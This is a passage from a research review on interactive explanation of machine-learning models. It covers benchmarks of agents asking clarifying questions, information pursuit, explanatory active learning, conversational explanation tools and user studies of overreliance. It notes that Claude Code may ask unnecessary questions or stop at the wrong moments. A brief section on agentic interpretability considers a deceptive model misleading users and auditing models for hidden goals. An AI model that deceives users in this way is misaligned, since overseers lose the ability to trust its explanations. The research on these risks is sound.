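*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. Each of its 300 tasks had three to five hidden gaps, most of which emerged only after the agent had started work. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Llama-3.3-70B answered the agent's questions in place of a human. It gave the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table shows the results for database queries, where a pass means at least one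 success in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps its questions resolved | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models asked about few of the gaps. Gemini found more of them, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. No model passed more than 10% of the software repair tasks when it had to ask questions.

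These pass rates understate how well the models ask, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, will resolve all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved better measures whether agents notice what is missing, but it was also low for most of the models.

When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from exploring the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

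Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied how much reasoning ordinary models did before responding to ambiguous questions, and found that they generally asked for clarification less often when they reasoned more. They suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer instead of checking whether the model had understood the question.

### Whether the questions are useful

A question about a real gap is useless if the user can't answer it. Most users can share a stack trace (the list of program steps that led to a crash), but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this with another set of shortened fault reports. They classed a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The measure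 is approximate, because a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

They also used Shapley values to estimate which missing details mattered most. Error messages and similar evidence of the fault ranked highest, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They then trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions, rewarding it for questions that were answerable, not redundant, specific to the report and likely to matter. A separate agent did the repairs. Over a quarter of the trained model's questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

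The agent repaired 36.8% of 250 faults with the trained model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three faults, but the trained model asked fewer questions (3.0 per report, compared with 5.1). When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the agent's 22.4% with no questions. GPT-5 simulated the user throughout, so the experiment didn't measure how people react to questions they can't answer.

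*CONTRA* (2026) comes closer to the value-of-information rule because it selects questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. On *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, this method found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands, and it did better on a score that penalises unnecessary questions.

Training can also teach a model when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for resolving gaps in the information it was given without asking irrelevant questions. The model became better at asking and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about recognising missing information. However, the answers still came from software that replied only to questions about the planted gaps.

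### How much the answers help

Newer models benefit greatly from asking questions when the task has a separate stage for doing so. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could inspect the files and question the client without a time limit, but then had to write the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and another copy checked each reply before the agent received it.

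The table compares success rates with no answers, after asking and with complete information from the start.

| Study | Agent or source of questions | Answerer | No answers | After asking | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig | Questions from GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
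| Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig | Questions from the trained model | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |

In every row, asking closed more than half of the gap between no answers and complete information. The best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking. But the researchers told the agents to clarify important details, so the results show what agents can do with answers, not whether they would have asked unprompted.

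The simulated client was also unusually helpful, with accurate replies and unlimited patience. Even so, when Li and colleagues tested each agent separately on what the client wanted, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the agent's answers were wrong about requirements that the client had fully explained.

Their records of the original jobs support asking early. On average, 69% of the requirements that real clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Asking early is compatible with the finding that agents must look around first, since an agent can inspect the files and then ask questions before it writes any code.

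### When the answers may be wrong

All of these answerers were reliable by design. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, a benchmark that Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) published in October, tests what models do with answers that may be false. A language model must answer a question about an image it cannot see, so it questions a small vision model that can. The software asks the vision model each question five times, then gives the language model one of the replies and the number of the five that agreed with it.

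In one example, three of the vision model's five replies describe a woman as standing behind a man, but the model also describes the two as walking arm in arm. A careful questioner would notice the conflict and conclude that they are side by side.

The best language model got at most 67.7% of the questions right in any category, while people under the same conditions got between 69% and 92%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only questions that at least one person had solved under those conditions. They also didn't test the strongest models available in October.

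The differences in how people and models asked questions are more informative than their scores. People began by asking for a general description of the image 97% of the time, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, did so only 38% of the time. It was more likely to follow up by asking the vision model to confirm its current guess. On one set of questions, it was more than 70% confident after the first reply in 46% of its attempts, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model. The small model also reported slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

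Telling the models how many replies agreed usually helped with everyday scenes and charts, but sometimes hurt on questions about cultural knowledge, where the vision model could be consistently wrong. A person who repeated the same mistake five times would mislead the models in the same way. Agreement among replies is a poor substitute for the measured error rates the bird system used.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained one model on 1,800 of its own successful attempts. Its accuracy rose on some question sets and fell on others, so copying successful conversations did not teach it a general way to handle doubtful answers.

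### Agents at work with real users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the only large dataset in which people answer an agent's questions. It covers about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

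When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the situation that most of the benchmarks imitate. Another 12% were to request passwords or other access, which the agent could not have obtained by reasoning. Claude itself classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

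Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The interruption data suggest that it also fails to ask some necessary ones, because the most common reason users interrupted (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The simulated users in the coding benchmarks helped only when asked, whereas a real user who is watching may step in.

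## Whether asking for input counts as explaining

A question from a model gives the user information as well as requesting it. When the bird system asks about the colour of a throat, the user can infer that the throat still matters to the result. Asking for help might therefore itself be a form of explanation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A query shows what the model is unsure of.
2. The change in the output after the reply shows how much that fact counts.
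3. A chain of queries and replies accounts for the final output.

In the example with four sparrows, if the system asks about the chest and the user answers "striped", the probability of song sparrow rises from 0.40 to 0.64. The user learns that the chest was worth asking about and that stripes make a song sparrow more likely, without any separate explanation.

### What a question reveals

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a study of robots that learn a person's preferences by asking questions, supports the claim that a system's questions reveal what it is unsure about. The questions that teach a robot most are not necessarily the ones that reveal most about what it knows, so the method balances the two aims. Robots that chose questions only for what they revealed learned as slowly as robots that asked at random. Robots that balanced both aims learned as fast as robots that maximised information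 gain, and participants could tell which parts of the task the robot was still unsure about and when it was ready to use. How much a question reveals therefore depends partly on whether the robot was designed to choose revealing questions.

The user also has to know how the system picks its questions. Wah and colleagues' version favours quick answers as well as informative ones, so it may ask about a bird's chest even when a question about the bill would reduce the model's uncertainty more. A user would therefore be mistaken to assume that the question shows where the model is most uncertain.

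A language model's uncertainty may be badly measured, because its probabilities often don't match its accuracy. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had one model question another to guess which of 20 animals was the answer. The guesser's uncertainty, computed from its own probabilities, barely changed as answers came in, so it was a poor guide to the next question. They replaced it with the expected size of a conformal prediction set, the kind of candidate list that Ren and colleagues' robot used. Accuracy rose from 65% to 83% with free-text replies, but only from 31% to 37% with yes-or-no replies, where a method that looks several questions ahead reached 57%.

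The claim about the change in the output also needs qualifying, because the change depends on when the reply arrives. In the earlier Shapley example, seeing the bird's breast raised the score by 0.4 when the breast came first and by 0.6 when the head was already visible. A chain of questions follows only one order, so it shows how each answer changed the output at that point, not how important the feature is in general.

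### Information pursuit

In most systems that ask questions, the output also depends on information the questions don't cover. Information pursuit, which Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996, removes that dependence by design. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) used it to build classifiers whose output depends on the input only through a chain of readable questions and answers.

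The user first supplies a set Q of questions, such as the 312 yes-or-no questions about birds. The software then works through each photograph like this:

1. It picks the question whose answer has the highest expected information gain about the label Y. It has no answers yet, so it starts with the same question for every photograph.
2. It obtains the answer and updates the probability of every label.
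3. It picks the next question by the same rule, given the answers so far: q_(k+1) = argmax over q of I(q(X); Y | first k answers).
4. It stops when no remaining question has an expected gain above a small number ε. In a simpler version, it stops when the most probable label reaches 1 − ε. The condition has to hold for several steps in a row.
5. It outputs the most probable label, and the chain is the explanation.

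Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose questions by the same rule as the bird system, but the photograph no longer contributes a score of its own. They also dropped the assumption that answers are independent once the species is given, and trained a model to learn which answers tend to occur together. This is the clearest example of explanation by asking, but a neural network, rather than a person, answers the questions about birds.

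In one example, the software identifies a great crested flycatcher through a chain of questions. The first five establish that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose bill and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts, which leaves four likely species. The sixth, about a black breast, eliminates the green jay and Scott's oriole. The seventh separates the flycatcher, which has a buff back, from the tropical kingbird, which has a greyish one. After nine questions, the model is 99% confident.

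The table gives the accuracy of these chains, and of classifiers that had more information.

| Task | Average questions asked | Chain | Same model, all answers | Opaque network, all answers | Opaque network, original input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 14.7 of 312 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 199.3 of 1,000 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 86.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 of 676 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
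| Clothing | 14.5 of 676 | 85.6% | 87.6% | 88.4% | 96.7% |

For birds and news, stopping early barely lowers accuracy. The model loses accuracy because the questions leave out information in the original input. For example, the news questions cover only whether given words appear, so the model gets no information about word order. The accuracy gap for birds has also grown since 2022 because specialised classifiers have improved.

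The news chains are also hard to accept as explanations because they are far longer than the text they explain. The average headline and its short description contain about nine of the 1,000 words, so most answers are "no". One chain ran to 125 questions before settling on "Travel". To make it readable, Chattopadhyay and colleagues displayed only the 20 questions that changed the probabilities most. This summary is useful, but it lacks the completeness that distinguishes the method from a heat map.

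They also compared their chains with heat-map methods. For each image of a digit, they took the patches that a heat-map method highlighted most strongly, using as many as the chain had used. The chain's patches identified 96.8% of the digits, compared with 88.0% for the best heat-map method. On clothing, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, beat the chain by 88.4% to 85.6%. The test measured how well the patches identified the correct label, but a heat map is supposed to show what some other network relied on, so it could do that faithfully and still score badly.

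Later versions extend the method to other kinds of questions. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) learns the set of questions from data instead of taking it from the user. This saves work, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues had objected to learned concepts because nobody can guarantee that they mean what the user thinks they mean.

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *IP-CRR*, classify written chest X-ray reports using 520 facts mined from earlier reports. A language model checks whether the report supports each fact and can output "unknown", which matters because a report may not mention the heart, for example. They scored the method by average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every report with the finding above every report without it. On all six findings tested, the method scored higher than a concept bottleneck model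 and lower than a fully retrained opaque model. The gap with the opaque model was small for lung opacity (0.972 against 0.984) and very large for calcification of the aorta (0.578 against 0.992), perhaps because few of the 520 facts concern calcification of the aorta.

### Opaque choices and opaque answers

A chain can be readable even though the process that chose the questions is not. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, replaced the calculation of information gain with a deep network, g, that picks the next question directly. They trained it together with a classifier, f, by minimising

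average of D( P(Y | X) ‖ f(S + the answer to g(S)) )

Here S is a random set of earlier questions and answers, and D measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones given the whole input. They proved that the best possible g picks the question with the highest information gain. On digits, each choice took 0.11 seconds instead of 47. On birds, the chains averaged 18.8 questions and 75.2% accuracy.

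Nobody can tell why the network g chose a particular question, but this matters less than one might expect because g receives only the earlier questions and answers, never the photograph. Its choice therefore can't convey anything about the bird that a reader of the chain doesn't already have.

The situation is different if the chooser sees the whole input. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that when a selector, which picks the important features, is trained together with a predictor that uses them, the selection can come to encode the prediction. Suppose the selector recognises the species from the full photograph, then reveals the bill of every song sparrow and the tail of every chipping sparrow. The predictor can name the species from which part it receives, whatever that part looks like, and a user shown the bill will wrongly believe that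 its shape was the evidence. To detect this, Jethani and colleagues score the selection with a separate predictor trained to work from any subset of the features.

Language-model agents usually see a lot before they ask the user a question. A coding agent may have read every file in a project, so both its question and its finished program depend on much more than the user's reply. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a teaching program keeps an explicit set of probabilities, updates it after each reply and asks the question with the highest expected gain. Anyone can check the question against those probabilities. Language models then train on the program's behaviour, and someone would have to test whether their questions still follow from their stated beliefs.

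The classifier f in the 2023 version is also opaque. A reader knows which answers it used but not how it combined them, and Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps. The chain is still more informative than a heat map because it shows the probabilities after every answer, and anyone can change an answer and run f again.

The answers are a bigger weakness. The network that answers the bird questions learned from labels that, like those of Koh and colleagues, are identical for every bird of a species. It could learn to recognise a great crested flycatcher first and then report the features that species has. The chain would then present the yellow belly as evidence for the species, although the network had inferred the belly from the species. This problem doesn't arise for news, where software checks whether a word is present, or when the answers come from a person who can see the bird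 but doesn't know its name.

### Hints, concepts and permission

Some queries reveal a model's uncertainty but explain very little else. The segmentation network of Rupprecht and colleagues queries the user about a pixel whose label is uncertain, and the answers make the network much more accurate. But the answers work by rescaling unnamed internal values, and the user learns only that labelling one pixel changed the labels of others. Better accuracy after a hint is evidence that the hint was useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone understands the model better.

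Explaining does not require asking for input. A user can read a concept bottleneck model's concept values without intervening or answering a question, although leakage can make those values misleading. A query could still help by directing the user's attention to the few concepts out of 112 that are worth checking.

An agent that asks permission to delete a file may have no doubt that it should. It asks because a rule requires consent for that action, and a "yes" gives it permission rather than information. The user learns what the agent is about to do, which helps with oversight, but not why. An agent that offers a choice between two approaches reveals more, because the user sees which alternatives it considered.

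### Explaining the prediction and correcting the explanation

In the examples so far, the query had to serve as the explanation. A designer can also attach an explanation to it. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, did this for active learning, where a model asks for labels during training. As Teso and colleagues note, ordinary active learning discloses nothing about what the model has learned or what effect an answer has on it. Teso and Kersting's method, called caipi, repeats the following loop:

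1. The learner selects an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about, and predicts its label.
2. LIME, or another method of that kind, explains the prediction.
3. The user sees the example, the prediction and the explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part.
4. The software turns the marks into new training examples and retrains the model.

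Suppose the learner correctly predicts "song sparrow", but LIME gives the leaves a large coefficient. The user marks the leaves. The software makes several copies of the photograph with the leaves altered, labels them "song sparrow" and adds them to the training data, which makes the leaves less useful as a clue. Unlike a hint, this correction changes f, so it affects predictions for every later photograph.

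Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the model scored 97.8% on the training pictures and 48.2% on the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the test score to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. This is a large effect, but software supplied the corrections, which were always correct and complete, whereas a person would have to notice the patch and mark it.

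In another test, two rules fitted a set of tiny images equally well. Corrections steered one type of model towards whichever rule the researchers chose but had little effect on another type. A correction can only help if the model can learn what the user means.

In a separate study without corrections, seventeen students watched a model learn to classify simple black-and-white images. The three sessions used identical examples and predictions and differed only in the explanations. The table shows the share of students who answered "yes" to each question afterwards.

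| Explanations in the session | Did it learn to classify correctly? | Did it learn the correct rule? | Would you like to test it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 35.3% | 82.4% |
| Became correct | 76.5% | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Stayed wrong | 29.4% | 11.8% | 41.2% |

The students were right to distrust a model that relied on the wrong pixels, and they could not have spotted this flaw from its predictions. But the sample is very small, and each student saw all three sessions, so earlier sessions may have influenced later answers.

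Strictly, LIME explains the predicted label, although Teso and Kersting describe the learner as explaining its query. The user learns why the model classifies this bird as a song sparrow, but not why it selected this bird for the query instead of another.

### Errors that the model does not suspect

A model that asks only when it is unsure will not ask about its confident mistakes. If the explanations come attached to the queries, the user never sees an explanation of those mistakes either, and may form too high an opinion of the model. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call this narrative bias. They define it after T queries as

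NB = (1/T) · Σ L_t(x_t) − R_T

L_t(x_t) is the model's error on the example queried at step t, and R_T is the final model's average error on all examples. If a model gets 10% of its queried birds wrong but 25% of all birds, NB is −0.15, which means the queries make the model look more accurate than it is.

One experiment demonstrated the problem on artificial data with 941 blue points and 100 red points, with the red points in 25 separate clusters. After 140 queries, the learner was still querying points near the red clusters it had already found, where it already performed well, and had missed the others.

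Their results on real data are less alarming than the name "narrative bias" suggests. In the experiments they measured it with F1, an accuracy score for which higher is better, so a positive value means the queries make the model look better than it is. When the learner asked about the examples it was least sure of, the value was negative on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets. The queries made the model look worse than it was, as expected when a model asks about hard cases. The value became positive on all 15 only after the researchers planted clusters of mislabelled examples and increased the penalty for errors on them. Narrative bias is therefore a danger when a model has clusters of confident errors, not a general effect of asking questions. But a user can't tell from the queries whether such clusters exist.

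Information pursuit has a similar weakness within a single case, because it stops when the model's confidence is high or no further query is expected to add information. If a bird's species is missing from the list, the method could produce a short, tidy chain of queries that ends in a wrong name. Some coding agents in HiL-Bench also asked about few of the hidden gaps, so a user who judged the task by their questions would have thought it much clearer than it was.

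Popordanoska and colleagues' remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the person choose the examples. After each round of training, the software summarises the whole model h with a simpler one:

π(h) = argmin over g of [ M(h, g) + λ · Ω(g) ]

M is the disagreement between h and g, Ω is the complexity of g, and λ sets the balance between them. This formula covers all inputs, while LIME uses almost the same one near a single input. The result is usually 5 to 30 rules. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicts death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase level is above 73. A doctor could quickly judge whether the rule is plausible and supply a patient who contradicts it. The software adds that patient to the training data and refits the model.

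On the artificial data, this method's F1 averaged 0.70 over training, compared with at most 0.55 for the alternatives in the main comparison. It was best or tied for best on seven of the 15 datasets with planted errors. It also had the lowest narrative bias on nearly every dataset, but that result means little because the simulated supervisor supplied mistakes whenever it could find any, so the examples made the model look as bad as possible. This protects users from overconfidence but doesn't give them an accurate picture of the model.

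The simulated supervisor also knew the correct labels and usually went straight to the worst rule. Making it less attentive did little harm, but even then it recognised every mistake it saw, and real people might not. Reading a set of rules is also more work than checking one prediction. The rules only approximate the model, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies to them. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The model would normally choose the examples, and the user would see the rules periodically, on request, or when the model's queries stopped helping.

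### When a query explains

A query explains an output to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- The system asks because it is unsure about the case, and the user knows how it chooses its questions.
- The user can see the output before and after the reply.
- The process that chooses the questions and computes the output has no hidden source of information about the case.
- The answers mean what their wording suggests, and the chain is short enough to read.

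Branson and colleagues' bird system comes close to meeting all of them when it runs without computer vision. The user supplies every answer, and the system combines the answers by Bayes' rule, using error rates that anyone can look up. But that version was by far the slowest in the simulations. The faster versions start from probabilities that an opaque program computed from the photograph, and their questions explain only how the user's replies changed those probabilities. Most language-model agents have the same limitation. Their questions can show what difference the user's reply made, but anything the agent had already concluded needs a separate explanation.

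## Explanations given in conversation

Users can question a model as well as answer its questions. Much of the case for letting them do so comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed this research for AI researchers, most of whom did not know it.

### The listener decides what needs explaining

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. They expect to hear only some of the causes, and the explainer chooses which ones based on assumptions about what the listener already believes. In this sense explaining is a social exchange, even when it doesn't use words.

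Weld and Bansal illustrate the foil with a classifier that labels a photograph "indigo bunting". If the user wonders why the label wasn't "chickadee", the explanation is that the bird is blue. If the user wonders why it wasn't "denim trousers", the explanation should mention wings and a beak, since denim is also blue. Heat-map software cannot determine which comparison the user wants.

Knowing the foil also makes the explanation shorter. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the explainer then needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. For example, mentioning the streaks on a bird's breast may be enough to explain why it is a song sparrow and not a chipping sparrow.

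Weld and Bansal also apply the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs but no more. Listeners need different amounts of information, so Weld and Bansal want explanation systems to learn about the user's background and accept follow-up questions. Tutoring software already tracks what a student knows, but developers usually have to design the tracking by hand for each subject.

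People who use explanations at work say they want to be able to discuss them. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. All 26 liked getting some understanding of the model, but 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation. When the interviewers asked what would improve explanations, 24 brought up dialogue themselves.

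Just as many (24) disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method. A conversation would spare these users from writing code, but they would still find it hard to judge whether the answers were right. Interviews also show only what people expect to help them, which may not be what actually helps.

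### Turning a question into an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers typed questions about any classifier that works on tables of data. It handles each question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a short program, written in a language that resembles the database language SQL.
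2. Software runs the program on the data and the classifier.
3. The system puts the results into a written reply.

The program combines operations from a fixed list. One operation selects a group of patients, another changes a feature, and others run the classifier, rank the features, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the errors. In a sample conversation about a model that predicts diabetes, the user asks about patients over 30:

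| Question | Main operation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict? | Run the classifier | Diabetes for 53.2% of them |
| What if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 higher? | Change BMI, then run the classifier | Diabetes for 69.9% |
| How important is BMI? | Rank the features | Average rank of 2.86 out of 8 |
| Which patients does it typically get wrong? | Find patterns in the errors | Several groups, including one of 53 patients with 62.3% errors |

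One of the operations retrieves the previous selection, so the user doesn't have to repeat "over 30" each time. The system also chooses the explanation method. It runs several, measures how closely each matches the classifier, and uses the most accurate.

These answers are still post-hoc explanations, since asking about a higher BMI produces new predictions for edited patient data and leaves the original predictions unchanged. The language model that translates the questions takes no part in predicting diabetes. All the information about the classifier comes from operations that a programmer could have run without the conversation.

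Translating questions into programs adds a source of error. On three sets of test questions, the best translator produced exactly the right program for 64–77% of questions. This fell to 24–51% when a question needed a combination of operations that was not in the training examples. The translator was a small language model by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better. But Slack and colleagues restrict it to programs that the software can run, so a misunderstood question usually produces a sensible-looking answer to a different question instead of an error message. The replies restate which data was selected, as in "on data with age greater than 30", so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

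### When the model takes the initiative

TalkToModel waits for questions, so it is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model should help people understand it in the way a good teacher would. They call a method agentic interpretability if it has these features:

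- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification or suggesting what to explore next.
- The explanation develops over several turns.
- The model forms a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user form a better picture of the model.

The model's information about the user can be as simple as their earlier statement that they had never heard of gravitational waves. It could also be an explicit record of what the user has understood so far.

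"Agentic" here describes how the model explains. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, to describe systems of AI agents that plan and act. Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its help.

Their main examples are hypothetical. In one, a superhuman chess program tutors a strong player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. The program names one of its strategic ideas, sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers questions about them. To test whether the player has learned the idea, someone shows them new positions and checks whether they agree with the program about when the idea applies. This test measures a form of simulatability. If the program's judgement is unavailable, the tester can instead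 measure whether the player's results improve.

### Objections to agentic interpretability

The approach depends on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could use its understanding of the user to mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool in that case, but argue that the most advanced language models of 2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up in understanding them. They also suggest that researchers question a model while switching off or strengthening parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A lying model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. This is a better safeguard than conversation alone because it adds evidence the model doesn't control, but ordinary users can't do it.

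Even an honest model may explain its behavior incorrectly. Kim and colleagues concede that models often can't identify the reasons for their own behavior, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person can work out the reasons with the model by trying hypothetical cases. That is plausible if someone actually runs those cases and compares the results with the model's predictions about itself. Otherwise, the person and the model may agree on a false explanation.

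A conversation also covers only what comes up in it. Kim and colleagues accept this objection almost entirely. They consider conversation an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They claim that conversation suits other purposes, such as teaching people what a model knows.

Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine. Everyone who looks at a heat map sees the same picture and can criticise it, whereas each user has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model to write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which the user can check and correct. This would record what the user concluded. But an auditor still couldn't rerun the conversation, and a model that had misled the user could repeat the error in its report.

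The result also depends on how the conversation goes. Two experts with the same training may prefer different kinds of explanation, and a slight change in wording can lead a language model to a substantially different answer. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because the person's replies are part of the explanation method, which makes controlled comparisons very difficult. They propose using language models as stand-ins for users during development and real people for the final tests. This would make testing cheaper, but the things that confuse a person may not confuse a model.

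### Effects on understanding

Kim and colleagues report no experiments, but other researchers have tested simpler kinds of interaction. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues recruited 199 people online to study an algorithm for graduate school admissions. The algorithm used a linear formula to sort applicants into four grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could edit an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others browsed a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the details added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered.

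Participants then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some details so that participants couldn't answer from common sense, for instance by assuming that better grades help. The table gives the averages implied by their estimates.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
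| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Editable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Editable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

Editing raised scores by 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and added a little over four minutes. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of about two answers, but their baseline for that figure appears to include the control group. The chart improved scores but did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better, perhaps because it also showed them how complicated the algorithm was.

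This is good evidence that interaction helps people predict a simple model, but it may overstate how much they learned. The recorded time includes use of the interface while answering, which suggests that participants could keep it open. Those who could edit an applicant's profile could then try a change and see the answer. The extra time may also explain part of the gain.

Conversation has not shown a similar advantage. Weld and Bansal used English in their sample dialogue only for illustration, and thought a graphical interface would probably work better. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared conversational and graphical interfaces with 306 participants, who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and then made a final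 decision.

One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for editing the applicant's details. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a scripted chat that referred back to the participant's own reasons, or a chat with GPT-4 in which they could type anything. Because the explanations were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the interface better than most comparisons do.

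He and colleagues expected the scripted chats to produce better understanding than the dashboard. They describe such an improvement in their abstract and conclusion, but the differences in self-rated understanding were not statistically significant. They also compared the three features each participant named as most important with the SHAP ranking, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the other groups given explanations. The test is imperfect because participants named the features behind their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI system perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

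### Effects on decisions

The loan experiment also measured how people used the AI's advice.

| Explanations | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using the person's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
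| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, but none significantly improved accuracy. Participants accepted more good advice but also abandoned more of their own correct answers, so the effects largely cancelled out. On the most direct measure of overreliance, shown in the last column, all four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without them, and the GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

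All five groups would have been more accurate, at 70%, if they had accepted every recommendation. The GPT-4 group overruled the AI in only 11% of cases, but the averages imply that the AI had been right in about four out of five of those cases, compared with about two out of three in the group without explanations. The chat therefore made people overrule the AI less often without making them better at choosing when to do so.

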